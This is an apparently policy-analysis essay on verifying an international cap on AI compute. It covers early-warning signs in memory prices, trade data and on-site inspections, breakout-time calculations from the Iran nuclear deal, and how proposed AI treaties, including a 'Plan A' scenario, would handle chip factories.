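DRAM contract prices, which memory makers agree with large customers, rose about 420 percent in 2025, from $3.75 in January to $19.50 in November, according to The Korea Herald's *DRAM prices jump 420% as wafer supply shifts to AI chips*, which cites TrendForce. The figure may describe only one type of chip, since the same article gives a TrendForce forecast of a 45 to 50 percent rise for ordinary DRAM in the fourth quarter, which would leave a 3.5-fold rise for the rest of the year. The article also reports that DDR5 prices had risen for ten months in a row, so the increase began around February.

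Samsung's HBM sales volume jumped by more than 80 percent in the third quarter of 2025, five to seven months after prices started rising. Part of that jump probably had other causes, such as customers approving Samsung's products. New factory capacity takes much longer, and SK hynix's M15X will reach full output about 22 months after the price rise began.

A government order to move wafers from ordinary DRAM to HBM would also cause a shortage, but memory makers' stocks would delay it. Moving another tenth of all DRAM wafers would cut ordinary DRAM output by about 13 percent, as calculated earlier. The cut would start about four months after the move, because wafers take about that long to process. Stocks that would last D days with no production can cover a 13 percent shortfall for D/0.13 days.

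| Stocks when the diversion begins | Time they cover the shortfall | Shortage appears after |
|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 2½ months | 6½ months |
| 2½ weeks | 4½ months | 8½ months |
| 10 weeks | 18 months | 22 months |

The first accelerators using the extra HBM would be ready after about eight months. Prices would therefore give a month or two of warning if stocks were very low, and none if stocks were high. Buyers might push prices up sooner if memory makers told them to expect smaller deliveries.

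The first two rows match recent conditions. The Korea Herald put suppliers' stocks at two to three weeks in late 2025. Samsung and SK hynix had less than 10 days' worth in the third quarter of 2026, according to Kim in *AI spending surge could trigger unprecedented memory chip shortage, KB Securities warns*. The ten-week row is an assumed figure for a slump, or for an industry that a cap had left with spare capacity.

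Long-term contracts came after the shortage. Large American cloud companies were offering them in late 2025, and in October 2026 SK hynix (2026) said they covered more than half of its production capacity for 2027 and 2028. It had 14 such customers, up from 10 a quarter earlier (Korea JoongAng Daily, *SK hynix says DRAM, HBM booked through 2029*, 2026). The contracts usually run for five years, keep prices within an agreed band and require deposits (董, *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会*, 2026).

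These contracts are better evidence of future output than a customer's forecast, because a buyer who cancels may lose its deposit. But their price bands will make prices a less useful sign, because prices would move less in a sudden shortage.

Customers' contracts would also reveal a forced diversion. If a government took more than about half of SK hynix's output, the company would have to break its commitments to some customers, most of them probably foreign. They would notice the first missed delivery even if no one published a figure.

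### Monthly revenue and trade statistics

Companies listed in Taiwan report their revenue every month, by about the tenth of the following month. TSMC's monthly figure would barely change if it switched wafers from phone chips to accelerators on the same process, because it charges similar prices for both. Only its quarterly accounts separate phone revenue from high-performance computing revenue. Wafers spend about three months in the fab, so the switch would appear in those accounts roughly four to seven months after it happened. The first accelerators would be finished after five or six months.

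Trade statistics appear almost as quickly. For October 2026, South Korea published its exports on 1 November, Taiwan on 9 November and Japan on 18 November. But these figures measure value, so price rises can look like extra production. WAM's *Korea's exports hit US$115.3 billion in October* (2026) gives South Korea's chip exports as $56.4 billion, up 259 percent from a year earlier. Even if the quantity had grown by a quarter, prices would have nearly tripled. Higher prices also lifted the export totals of Taiwan and Japan, according to NOWnews' *創歷史新高！台灣10月出口首破900億美元 AI需求帶旺電子業* (2026) and Bloomberg's *Japan’s exports set record in October on strong chip-related demand* (2026).

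Large purchases can be hard to see in monthly export totals. Samsung's estimated shipment of 7 million HBM stacks to China in December 2024 would have been worth about $1 billion at an assumed $150 a stack. That equals about 7 percent of South Korea's chip exports in October 2025, but only 2 percent of the much larger total a year later.

Taiwan's machinery exports rose 35.5 percent to $2.88 billion in October 2026, mainly because chipmakers were expanding, according to *AI需求帶動科技產品出口 台灣10月貿易總額創歷史新高* (何, 2026). Export orders, which companies usually fill within a few months, rose 78.3 percent to almost $124 billion, according to *Taiwans Wirtschaft wächst durch KI-Boom um über 13 Prozent* (news.at).

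Taiwan's total exports, by contrast, would have been a poor warning sign. They began a run of year-on-year growth in November 2023, after Nvidia's data-centre sales had already more than doubled, and grew every month through October 2026. The run passed the previous record of 34 months, set between 1985 and 1988, according to Focus Taiwan's *September exports hit record monthly high, extend growth to 35 months* (2026).

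### Measured leads

The table counts months from the date each sign became public, or from the event itself for construction and prices. The June 2024 date assumes that CoWoS capacity grew steadily between Epoch AI's year-end figures.

| Sign | Date | Rise in output that followed | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Packaging boom** | | | |
| Nvidia forecasts a jump in sales | May 2023 | Data-centre revenue up 141% in May–July 2023 | 0–2 months |
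| Nvidia reports larger supply commitments | August 2023 | CoWoS capacity twice its mid-2023 level, about June 2024 | 10 months |
| Taiwan reports renewed export growth | December 2023 | The same | 6 months |
| **Memory shortage** | | | |
| SK hynix starts building M15X | April 2024 | HBM output from 2026, full capacity at the end of the year | 20 months or more, then 32 |
| DDR5 prices start rising | February 2025 | Samsung's HBM sales jump in Q3 2025; M15X full at end of 2026 | 5–7 months, then 22 |
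| Stocks fall to two or three weeks | November 2025 | M15X at full capacity | 13 months |
| ASML reports record bookings | January 2026 | More DRAM wafers in 2027 | 11–23 months |

These are intervals between events, and the earlier event did not always cause the later one. SK hynix, for example, began M15X well before prices rose. The lead times also look better in hindsight, because an observer in August 2023 could not know which of Nvidia's suppliers would expand, or how fast.

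In the memory shortage, prices rose about ten months before ASML reported its record bookings, because chipmakers waited for evidence of demand before they bought more machines. A government planning a breakout wouldn't need that evidence, so it might order machines first, and prices might rise later or not at all.

Quarterly reporting shortens the warning further. If Nvidia had signed a large new contract on 1 May 2023, its accounts would first have included it on 23 August, 16 weeks later. Half-finished chips can become accelerators in about two months, so a surge that starts with them could produce accelerators before the contract appeared in the accounts.

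### False alarms and the effect of a cap

Almost every sign in this section has been rising for a year or more during an ordinary commercial boom. Demand for ASML's machines exceeds its planned capacity for 2027 and 2028, and some customers already want to place orders for 2030. A government that placed an unusual order now would join a long queue.

TSMC added about 32,000 wafers a month of CoWoS capacity in 2025, so a secret line of 5,000 would have equaled about a sixth of that. Under a cap that allowed only replacement tools, an order for such a line could stand out because it would be hard to explain.

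How useful the sign is depends on how often it appears when nobody is cheating. Suppose a breakout has a 1 percent chance of beginning in any given quarter. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that one is under way once the sign appears. The table's inputs are invented for illustration.

| Situation | Sign appears if there is a breakout | Sign appears if there is none | Probability of a breakout, given the sign |
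|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial boom | 90% | 30% | 3% |
| Cap with few legitimate orders | 90% | 3% | 23% |
| The same cap, and a state that hides its orders | 30% | 3% | 9% |

Even in the best case, about three in four alarms would be false, so the signs would be most useful for deciding where to send inspectors. They would be a weak basis for imposing sanctions or leaving the agreement.

A cap would also weaken some of the signs. Analysts track DRAM prices and packaging capacity because investors and buyers pay for the figures, and fewer would pay if the market shrank. Prices would be less informative too, because factories with spare capacity and full warehouses can raise output without causing a shortage. If the cap still allowed phone and PC chips, booms in those products would still cause false alarms in wafer, memory and trade data. A cap would probably make purchases of HBM stacking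 and CoWoS tools, which have few uses outside AI, a better warning sign and make almost every other sign worse.

### A state that publishes little

A government that controls its chipmakers can order them to stop publishing accounts, and it can fix memory prices and allocate wafers by decree. It can also keep the accelerators at home, in which case exports would fall or stay flat while production rose, and an observer waiting for them to rise would miss the surge.

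China does not say how many advanced wafers it makes, but it cannot stop its foreign suppliers from reporting their sales. ASML reports that China accounted for 23 percent of its equipment sales in the third quarter of 2026. That figure covers every Chinese buyer and includes tools for mature nodes, so it is not enough on its own to distinguish a breakout from ordinary expansion. Chinese orders for foreign memory are just as ambiguous. Korean media reported in October 2026 that Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance were seeking long-term contracts for server memory, and that some buyers wanted terms lasting until 2035. Such contracts could be normal business planning or a way to build up a reserve.

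As China's own toolmakers improve, fewer of its tool purchases will appear in foreign companies' accounts. If a country suddenly stopped publishing data it used to report, that would itself be a sign, though its government could cite commercial secrecy, much as ASML cited share-price swings when it stopped publishing bookings.

### What inspectors on site would see

Inspectors inside a factory could see changes that reach the public months later, if at all.

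| Change | Public evidence | Evidence on site |
|---|---|---|
| Fab switches from phone chips to accelerators | Quarterly revenue by market, after 4–7 months | Accelerator masks and wafer starts, on the first day |
| Memory line switches to HBM | Higher DRAM prices, perhaps after 6 months or more | HBM masks, on the first day |
| New packaging line | Press reports and toolmakers' accounts | Tools arriving, 4–5 months before the first accelerators |
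| Stock of unfinished chips | Inventory value, each quarter, for listed firms | Number and type of logic dies and HBM stacks |

For a logic fab, inspectors would give five or six months of warning instead of almost none. If the memory also had to be made from blank wafers, they would give about eight months. Inspectors would also raise fewer false alarms, because an accelerator mask has no other purpose, while TSMC's revenue could rise for many reasons.

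Inspectors can check only the places they know about and may enter, so they would miss a packaging line in a converted warehouse or a stock of HBM in a shipping container. The best evidence of an undeclared site might come from the companies that supplied it, so access to toolmakers' delivery records could be nearly as useful as access to the fabs. An inspector could compare the serial numbers of all stacking and bonding machines sold with those of the machines in declared plants, and investigate any that were missing.

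## The Iran nuclear deal's limits on stocks and on production

The 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China (the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action) limited both Iran's stock of enriched uranium and its capacity to make more. That makes it a useful precedent for a compute cap that covers both chips and factories. The deal also let inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) number and count every rotor tube in Iran's centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, and match them against records.

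Natural uranium contains 0.7 percent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Power reactors typically need less than 5 percent and nuclear weapons about 90 percent. The same centrifuges can enrich uranium to either level, so any civilian enrichment plant brings a country closer to a bomb. Negotiators measured this by breakout time, the time Iran would need to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. The deal's limits would have kept breakout time at a year or more for at least ten years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026).

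The limits themselves appear in EEAS's *Annex I*, the copy of the deal's nuclear annex that the European Union's diplomatic service publishes.

| Subject | Limit or monitoring | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Running centrifuges | 5,060 of the IR-1 model | 10 years |
| Enrichment level | 3.67 percent | 15 years |
| Stock of enriched uranium | 300 kg of gas at up to 3.67 percent | 15 years |
| Enrichment sites | Natanz only | 15 years |
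| Stored centrifuges | Continuous IAEA monitoring | 15 years |
| Rotor tubes and bellows | IAEA counting and monitoring | 20 years |
| Uranium ore concentrate | IAEA monitoring | 25 years |

The IR-1 is Iran's oldest centrifuge model. The deal let another 1,044 IR-1s stay at Fordow, a second plant, but barred Iran from enriching uranium there for 15 years. Before the deal took effect in January 2016, Iran eliminated 98 percent of its uranium stockpile and removed more than 13,000 centrifuges, two-thirds of its total, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

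Under the deal, monitoring of centrifuge parts was to last ten years longer than the limit on running centrifuges, so inspectors would still have seen how many new machines Iran could build after it was free to run more.

### Calculating the breakout time

Analysts measure enrichment in separative work units (SWU), and the calculation is a division:

breakout time in months = SWU needed for one bomb / SWU done per month

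The Wisconsin Project's *Iran's Nuclear Potential Before the Implementation of the Nuclear Agreement* assumes a bomb with a 16-kilogram core, which takes about 4,000 SWU to make from natural uranium. Iran's IR-1 centrifuges averaged 0.79 SWU a year each. The 5,060 machines the deal permitted could do 333 SWU a month, so they would need 12 months to enrich enough uranium for one bomb.

A stock of low-enriched uranium shortens this time because part of the enrichment is already done. Starting from 1,053 kilograms of uranium gas at 3.5 percent, Iran would need 955 SWU, less than a quarter of the total, and 5,060 centrifuges could finish in 2.9 months. FPRI's *Seven Problems with John Kerry's Iranian Nuclear Clock* (2015) quotes two physicists who call such a stock "stored enrichment work". Each kilogram saves about 2.9 SWU, so the permitted 300 kilograms would save about 870.

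The table gives the breakout time in months for three centrifuge counts. Iran was running about 9,000 IR-1s before the deal and had installed 15,420 at Natanz.

| IR-1s running | No enriched stock | 300 kg | 1,053 kg or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,060 (the deal's limit) | 12.0 | 9.4 | 2.9 |
| 9,000 | 6.8 | 5.3 | 1.6 |
| 15,420 | 3.9 | 3.1 | 0.9 |

With both limits in force, the breakout time is 9.4 months, short of the promised year. The difference may come from the assumed size of the bomb. In the Washington Institute's *Iran's Nuclear Breakout Time*, Olli Heinonen, a former head of IAEA safeguards, assumes a bomb needs 27 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium, which takes about 5,000 SWU to produce. With those figures, the breakout time under the same limits is 12.4 months.

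Removing the stock limit alone cuts the breakout time from 9.4 months to 2.9. Removing the centrifuge limit alone cuts it to 5.3 months if Iran goes back to running 9,000 machines, and to 3.1 if it runs all the machines it had installed. So the stock limit lengthened the breakout time more than the centrifuge limit did, though only slightly more if Iran could also have run all its idle machines.

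Iran would still have needed time to build up a larger stock. The physicist David Albright estimated in his 2015 US Senate testimony, *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA)*, that 5,060 IR-1s would make about 100 kilograms of low-enriched gas a month. At that rate, Iran would reach the 300-kilogram limit in three months and then have to sell the surplus, blend it back to natural uranium or stop the machines. If it did none of these, it would take another seven or eight months to reach 1,053 kilograms.

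The stock limit gives other states more time to react, although it does not slow the centrifuges. Without it, Iran could do three-quarters of the work for a bomb while claiming to make reactor fuel, and other states would have under three months to react before it finished the rest. Under the limit, Iran violates the deal once its stock passes 300 kilograms, when most of the work is still ahead.

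The limit on enrichment level has a similar purpose. Enriching uranium to 20 percent takes about 90 percent of the effort needed to reach weapons grade, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* (2020).

Other states would have had less than the full year to respond. Heinonen divides breakout time into time to detect a violation and time to act on it. He expected inspectors to notice an open violation within two weeks and the IAEA's board to take another week or two. If Iran hid its work, laboratory results from environmental samples would take at least two months, and a second round of sampling and questions at least another month.

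### The surplus centrifuges

The deal let Iran keep the centrifuges it removed. Iran stored them in a hall at Natanz under continuous IAEA monitoring, along with pipework, valves and frequency inverters, which control the speed of the machines. Iran could take out an IR-1 only to replace a failed one, and the IAEA had to confirm the failure first. Iran could make new IR-1s only if the spares fell to 500 or fewer.

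This arrangement let the enrichment plant keep running without a working centrifuge factory. Under a compute cap, surplus accelerators could similarly serve as spares, and the factories that would otherwise replace worn-out chips could close. But the spares would then be available for a stockpile breakout.

Critics objected that Iran could put the centrifuges back. Ali Akbar Salehi, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, said in 2016 that Iran could restore its former capacity within 45 days. In the Foundation for Defense of Democracies' *Iran’s Breakout Time Drops Below Administration Benchmarks*, Heinonen judged this plausible because the equipment was intact and Iran had already made and installed more than 20,000 centrifuges.

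Iran's past installation rate suggests a slower pace. In inspection data collected by the Wisconsin Project, installed IR-1s at Natanz rose by about 2,260 between November 2012 and February 2013, or roughly 680 a month, among the fastest increases on record. Reinstalling 10,360 machines in 45 days would take about ten times that rate. Reinstallation should be quicker than first installation, since the machines exist and the crews have practice, but a tenfold gain seems optimistic.

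The next table shows how much the disagreement matters. It assumes that Iran starts with 300 kilograms of low-enriched uranium and 5,060 running centrifuges, then adds the other 10,360 at a steady rate. It ignores the time a new group of centrifuges must run before it yields any product.

| Time to reinstall all the IR-1s | Breakout time |
|---|---|
| 45 days | 3.6 months |
| 6 months | 5.1 months |
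| 12 months | 6.2 months |
| Never (machines destroyed) | 9.4 months |

Even if reinstallation took a year, keeping the machines would shorten the breakout time by about three months, or by nearly six if Salehi was right. A treaty that leaves fabs idle but intact involves the same trade-off.

The stored centrifuges were a greater risk because some were newer models. About 1,000 were IR-2ms, which the Washington Institute's *Iranian Nuclear Breakout* rates at 3 to 5 SWU a year each. Together they could do about as much enrichment work as all 5,060 permitted IR-1s. Installing only the IR-2ms would have cut the breakout time from 9.4 months to between 4 and 5.5 months. A treaty that puts chipmaking tools in storage would likewise gain most from removing or destroying the newest ones.

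The deal also allowed Iran to make up to 200 IR-6 and 200 IR-8 centrifuges a year from the end of year eight, at first without rotors. The Bipartisan Policy Center said this would effectively give Iran a "surge capacity" of advanced machines when the first set of limits ended. Albright expected breakout times to fall steadily after year 13, perhaps to days after year 15.

### After the United States left

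President Trump announced in May 2018 that the United States was leaving the deal. Iran kept to the limits for about another year, and the IAEA found the first breaches in July 2019. Independent analysts then updated their estimates as inspectors reported new figures. Albright and Burkhard (2020), in *Iranian Breakout Estimates and Enriched Uranium Stocks*, used computer simulations to adjust their calculations.

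| Date | Breakout time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Before the interim deal of late 2013 | 2–3 months | Arms Control Association |
| 2016 to early 2019 | about 12 months | Arms Control Association |
| February 2020 | 3.8 months (range 3.1–4.6) | Albright and Burkhard |
| June 2020 | 3–6 months | Arms Control Association |
| March 2022 | as little as one week | Congressional Research Service |
| May 2025 | probably less than one week | Congressional Research Service |

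The first large fall in breakout time came mostly from growth in the stock. In June 2020 Iran was running a little over 6,100 IR-1s, about the number the deal let it keep installed at Natanz and Fordow, plus several hundred advanced machines. Its stock of enriched uranium had grown to 1,088 kilograms. The formula gives 2.4 months for those IR-1s and a full stock enriched to 3.5 percent. The published estimates were longer, at least partly because some of the uranium was enriched to only 2 percent.

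The later fall in breakout time came from higher enrichment levels and better centrifuges. Iran took almost three years from its first breaches to reach a breakout time of about a week. A state in a hurry could presumably have moved much faster, because Iran was using its breaches to press for sanctions relief and notified the IAEA of them in advance.

Returning to the deal would not have restored the full one-year breakout time. US State Department officials said Iran's experience with advanced centrifuges would keep it below a year, according to the Congressional Research Service. JINSA (2022), a Washington policy institute critical of the deal, estimated 6.5 months if Iran kept those centrifuges in storage. Reinstating a lapsed compute cap could likewise fail to restore the original delay, since engineers would keep what they had learned about making chips during the lapse.

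In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged its known enrichment plants apart from one at Isfahan, which Iran declared last year but has never let the IAEA inspect, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). A second war began in February 2026. The newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat reports that Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, said in October that there were no signs of Iran trying to repair or rebuild the damaged plants. US and Iranian officials say that enrichment has not resumed.

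The IAEA estimates that Iran has 440.9 kilograms of uranium gas enriched to as much as 60 percent, which would need little further enrichment to reach weapons grade. Inspectors cannot verify where it is, and they have also lost track of 8,599.6 kilograms of lower-enriched material, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* (2026). The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity* (2026) reports that the IAEA's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council in September 2026.

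*US Intelligence Indicates Limited New Damage to Iran's Nuclear Program, Sources Say* (Slattery, Landay and Banco, 2026) reports that before the 2025 strikes, US agencies estimated Iran would need nine months to build a complete weapon, and that afterwards they estimated a year. The estimate did not change after the fighting in 2026. So wrecking most of Iran's known production added only about three months, probably in part because the stock of highly enriched uranium survived.

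Breakout time is also a limited measure. The one-year estimate covered only declared plants, although US agencies thought Iran was more likely to use secret ones. The Arms Control Association points out that breakout time measures a state's capacity, not its intent, and that a state would gain little from a single untested bomb.

### A breakout time for AI

In September 2026, shortly before a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, a proposal appeared online to design an AI pause in the same way. It would cap AI at a level from which a skilled, well-funded team would need at least two to three years to build gravely dangerous systems, meaning AI that can improve itself without human help or that can help people carry out attacks with biological weapons.

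The main reason to measure in time is that AI speeds up AI research. If each model helps build the next, the last fifth of the way to a dangerous system takes less time than the fifth before it. A model could therefore be harmless in itself and still leave too little time to stop a violator. Chip limits and model limits can also substitute for each other. A pause that permits a stronger model with a given number of chips might have the same breakout time as one that permits a weaker model with twice as many.

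The proposal calls for more than Iran's one year because AI progress is harder to predict. If the true time is a third of the estimate, an estimate of three years still leaves governments a year, which is enough time to act, but an estimate of one year leaves them four months, which may not be. Regulators would also tighten the limits when circumstances changed, for example by ordering companies to delete a permitted model after somebody published a more efficient training method.

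The biggest weakness is that AI has no equivalent of the 4,000 SWU. Analysts of Iran disagreed by about a quarter on the work needed for a bomb, and they could check centrifuge output against years of inspection reports. Nobody knows how much computing and research separates current models from self-improving ones. The proposal's examples allow for a threefold error, so a two-year target might provide only eight months.

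The target may also be out of reach without drastic cuts. The proposal estimates that self-improving AI is one to two years away at the current pace, and that models anyone can download are six to eight months behind the best private ones. Even if companies deleted every private model, a violator that matched today's pace could start from the downloadable ones and reach self-improving AI in only 18 to 32 months. Chip limits would have to provide the rest of the delay, and the proposal leaves their design to others.

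Lowering the threshold during the pause would also be politically difficult. Iran knew in 2015 what it would have to give up and for how long, but companies and states in this scheme would be agreeing to delete valuable models whenever a regulator revised its estimate. They would have reasons to dispute every revision. Unpublished improvements in training methods would shorten the breakout time without the regulator knowing.

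The proposal treats the political collapse of the Iran deal as largely unrelated to its design. That is fair as far as the breakout calculation is concerned, since breakout time was still about a year when the United States left. But that year was meant for responding to Iranian cheating, and it did not protect against another party abandoning the agreement.

### Where the comparison fails

Low-enriched uranium needs further enrichment before it can be used in a bomb, so a state with tonnes of it but no centrifuges cannot make one. Iran's stock and its production capacity were therefore dangerous mainly in combination. AI accelerators need no further processing, so a state with enough of them could start a forbidden training run as soon as it had moved them or reset their software, even if every chip factory in the world had closed.

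An accelerator is closer to a centrifuge than to uranium because it does the processing, and a fab is closer to a centrifuge factory. A trained model is the nearest equivalent to Iran's enriched stock, because it stores the results of computing that a violator need not repeat. Iran could blend its uranium back to a natural level and inspectors could measure the result, but when a company deletes a model, inspectors cannot be sure that nobody kept a copy.

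Iran's permitted 300 kilograms of enriched uranium took a fixed amount off the work needed, shortening the breakout time from 12 months to 9.4. Extra accelerators speed up all the remaining work, so doubling a violator's stock could cut a 12-month training effort to about six months, provided the chips can work together efficiently. A model of an accelerator breakout therefore has to count existing and new chips together.

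AI chips are also far more numerous and more useful to the civilian economy. Iran gave up almost all its enriched uranium with little harm to its economy, because Russia had a contract to fuel Iran's only power reactor. The Wisconsin Project calculated that 9,000 IR-1 centrifuges would have needed 10.7 years to make one year's fuel for that reactor. Frontier AI chips run commercial services, and their owners would strongly resist a cut of 98 percent. The owners of millions of these chips cannot be identified from public information, so inspectors could not start with a complete inventory like the one the IAEA had for Iran's declared uranium.

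Chip production would be easier to police than centrifuge production, because several countries can supply centrifuge materials and parts but only ASML makes EUV machines. That advantage is weaker for accelerators made without EUV, such as China's.

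## What proposed AI treaties would do with chip factories

The Iran deal left more than 13,000 surplus centrifuges intact in storage, and critics argued about how quickly Iran could reinstall them. Anyone drafting a compute cap faces a similar choice about chip factories. Some drafts would keep the factories running under inspection. A plan from July 2026 would allow more to be built and rely on each side being able to destroy the other's. Some campaigners would dismantle them at the start. The table shows what would remain under each approach if it failed.

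| Approach | Accelerators left | Factories left |
|---|---|---|
| Monitored production | The full stock, gathered in declared sites | All monitored plants, still running |
| Ban on new AI chips | A stock that shrinks as chips wear out | Fabs making phone and PC chips |
| Growth, then destruction of data centres and factories | Small agreed reserves | Plants outside the destroyed zones |
| Growth, then destruction of data centres only | Small agreed reserves | All plants, after years of expansion |
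| Dismantling | Hidden and overlooked chips | Mature-node plants |

Most published proposals say little about factories. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight of them and found that six would track newly made chips and three would inspect chip factories, but only two would cap chip production or restrict exports of chipmaking tools. Those two are a proposal by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues for a global "pause button" and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which Aaron Scher and three colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published in 2025. Superintelligence here means AI that is substantially smarter than people at every mental task.

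### Keeping factories open under inspection

Scher and colleagues propose banning training runs that take more than 10²⁴ operations and supervising those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Governments would locate existing accelerators, move every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents into a monitored site and track new accelerators from the factory. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, any chip factory would have to stop production if inspectors could not track its output.

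Under the closely related treaty on the If Anyone Builds It website, inspectors could start by monitoring HBM production and the fabrication of logic dies, then follow the chips through packaging, testing and server assembly. They would also track EUV machines. According to the website, this should cause little disruption to other products, because inspectors can recognise an accelerator by its large HBM capacity and its circuits for multiplying matrices. The memory test is already unreliable, since Cerebras's WSE-3 uses no HBM and Huawei's Ascend 950PR probably uses a slower kind of memory. Inspectors would have to examine the logic dies too.

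Members could buy accelerators from each other with a presumption of approval, but chipmaking equipment would get no such presumption, because a factory keeps producing chips for many years after a country buys its tools. An EUV machine that makes 1,500 exposures a day can support about 3,200 wafers a month on a 5-nanometre process, which needs about 14 exposures per wafer. At 42 good dies per wafer, that is 1.6 million H100 dies a year, provided the buyer also has the rest of the fab, the memory and the packaging. A sale of 1.6 million finished H100s would add that many chips only once, and they wear out in a few years.

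Members could not sell accelerators or chipmaking tools to countries outside the treaty, which the drafters see as a reason to join. Outsiders could still rent monitored computing power in member states unless members banned that too. A country that left the treaty would keep its installed tools but lose access to new ones and, presumably, to the toolmakers' engineers.

If such a treaty failed, existing chips would matter before factories did. The If Anyone Builds It drafters calculate that 16 H100s running at half their peak 8-bit speed would take two years to reach the treaty's limit of 10²⁴ operations. On the same assumption, a declared site with 100,000 H100-equivalents would reach it in about three hours. Al Ramiah and colleagues set their limit at 10²⁵ operations, which the same site would reach in 28 hours. Two other proposals, by Andrea Miotti and colleagues and by Anthony Aguirre,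 set it at 10²⁷, which would take nearly four months. Factories would matter more to a breakout that needed 10²⁷ operations or more, because new accelerators would arrive in time to shorten the run.

The drafters partly address the risk from existing chips by proposing to gather them in known places, where other members could check that they were switched off, or destroy them if a government persistently broke the treaty. Large data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned, while owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips and use them remotely. The drafters' notes on gathering chips and monitoring production don't describe a similar arrangement for destroying fabs.

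If members could not monitor production or prevent smuggling, the drafters suggest banning all new AI chips. This would give up the benefits of those chips in permitted uses, and inspectors would still have to confirm that each plant had closed or made only other products. A fab that kept making phone chips could deliver its first AI chips about eight months after the ban failed, or a few months after that if the treaty had also removed the packaging lines.

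### Plan A and its destruction clause

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, wants computing power to keep growing during a slowdown. Its *AI 2040* recommends, rather than predicts, a scenario called Plan A, in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

Scott Alexander, who wrote a small part of the scenario, says in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) that chip companies and factories would send chips only to licensed customers. Auditors from both countries would check that the chips reached data centres open to inspection by the other side. Factories would also have to register with the government and accept inspections, according to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. Governments would limit how fast companies could add computing power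 and robots, and would auction permits to add them (Buteau, in *ai 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast*).

In *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson of the think tank Forethought calculates from the scenario's supplements that, even with those limits, computing power would grow about a hundredfold from 2030 to the start of 2033, and about another hundredfold by 2040. The first increase is about fivefold a year. The stock of accelerators only roughly tripled during the 2025 boom, so the scenario assumes that AI and robots will help build factories much faster than TSMC can today.

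The planners would rather add chips than improve algorithms because inspectors can count and guard chips, while any secret project can use a published algorithm. They also want enough computing power to use safer but less efficient methods, such as models that reason in text people can read.

The danger is that both sides would hold far more computing power if they went back to racing. The plan addresses this with "mutually assured compute destruction". The United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, within easy reach of China's forces, and China would put its own in Canada. Each side's chips would need regular encrypted messages from the other to keep working. If one side broke the deal, the other could stop sending the messages and destroy that side's data centres. Each side could also destroy its own data centres as it withdrew, so that the other could not seize them.

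If the deal collapsed, the United States and China would both fall back on reserves held in "cold storage". Forethought reports that these reserves would restore the balance from before the deal, with 80 percent for the United States, 8 percent for China and 12 percent for everyone else. In 2040, just before a collapse, the shares would be 35, 20 and 45 percent, respectively.

Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* reports that the planners estimate a 48 percent chance that the agreement would break down or become seriously impaired within ten years. They give the plan only a 3 to 15 percent chance of happening. If the yearly risk of failure were constant, it would be about 6 percent. The chance of failure would then be about 18 percent in the first three years and 30 percent in the following seven, so most failures would come after computing power had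 grown a hundredfold.

### The danger of accumulated compute

Davidson compares the extra chips to dry tinder piled up inside a city that has just stopped a fire at its gates. He worries about an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve their own software faster and faster. The planners estimate that every tenfold increase in computing power would make such an explosion about five times as fast. An explosion that would have taken a year with the computing power of 2030 would take two weeks after a collapse in 2033 and less than a day after one in 2040.

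Improvements in software would add to the danger. Companies would have to publish their new algorithms, and regulators would ban the most dangerous ones, so a government that broke the deal could start using all the banned methods at once. More countries and companies would also have enough computing power to try.

How much this matters depends on how dangerous AI already is. If an intelligence explosion would almost certainly kill everyone anyway, making it faster changes little. If the risk would otherwise be around 10 percent because a shortage of computing power would prevent an explosion, the extra chips could make the world much less safe than it would have been without the deal.

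The destruction clause is supposed to prevent this, but Forethought lists several ways it could fail. Inspectors might take days to notice a violation, and by then the explosion could be over or the violator could have copied its best models elsewhere. The violator might also send troops to defend its data centres.

The most serious problem is that neither country might carry out its threat to destroy the other's data centres. If the United States broke the deal, China could either destroy the American data centres and lose its own in return, or keep its data centres and join the race. Destruction would also cut China's computing power from about half the American level to a tenth. The fear of retaliation that keeps both sides from attacking in nuclear deterrence could here stop them from enforcing the deal. The critical essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* adds that the plan describes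 in detail the two countries' power to destroy each other's computing, but contains almost no procedures for making decisions.

### What happens to Plan A's factories

If a country's data centres were destroyed, its surviving factories could replace the chips. According to Forethought, Plan A therefore has the United States and China each confine their fabs and robots to special economic zones that the other could easily destroy. Astral Codex Ten also describes such zones, saying that all parties would monitor them and that AI could drive rapid economic growth only there.

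The growth rates show how much depends on those zones. If the stock of chips grows fivefold a year, factories must be making new chips at a rate of about 1.6 times the stock per year. By 2040 the stock grows about 1.6-fold a year, and factories make new chips at a rate of a little under half the stock per year. The table assumes that every factory survives the collapse and keeps working at the same rate, and it leaves out the replacement of worn-out chips.

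| Collapse at the start of | Stock compared with 2030 | Time to replace the destroyed stock | Time to make as much as existed in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2033 | 100 times | 7–8 months | about 2 days |
| 2040 | 10,000 times | 26 months | about 2 hours |

If the reserves together equalled the 2030 stock, the factories would double the reserves within days in 2033 and within hours in 2040. The new chips would need buildings, power and cooling before anyone could use them, so the speed of data centre construction would probably limit how fast usable computing power grew. Even so, destroying only the data centres would leave the winner of a race to rebuild with far more computing power than either side had before the deal.

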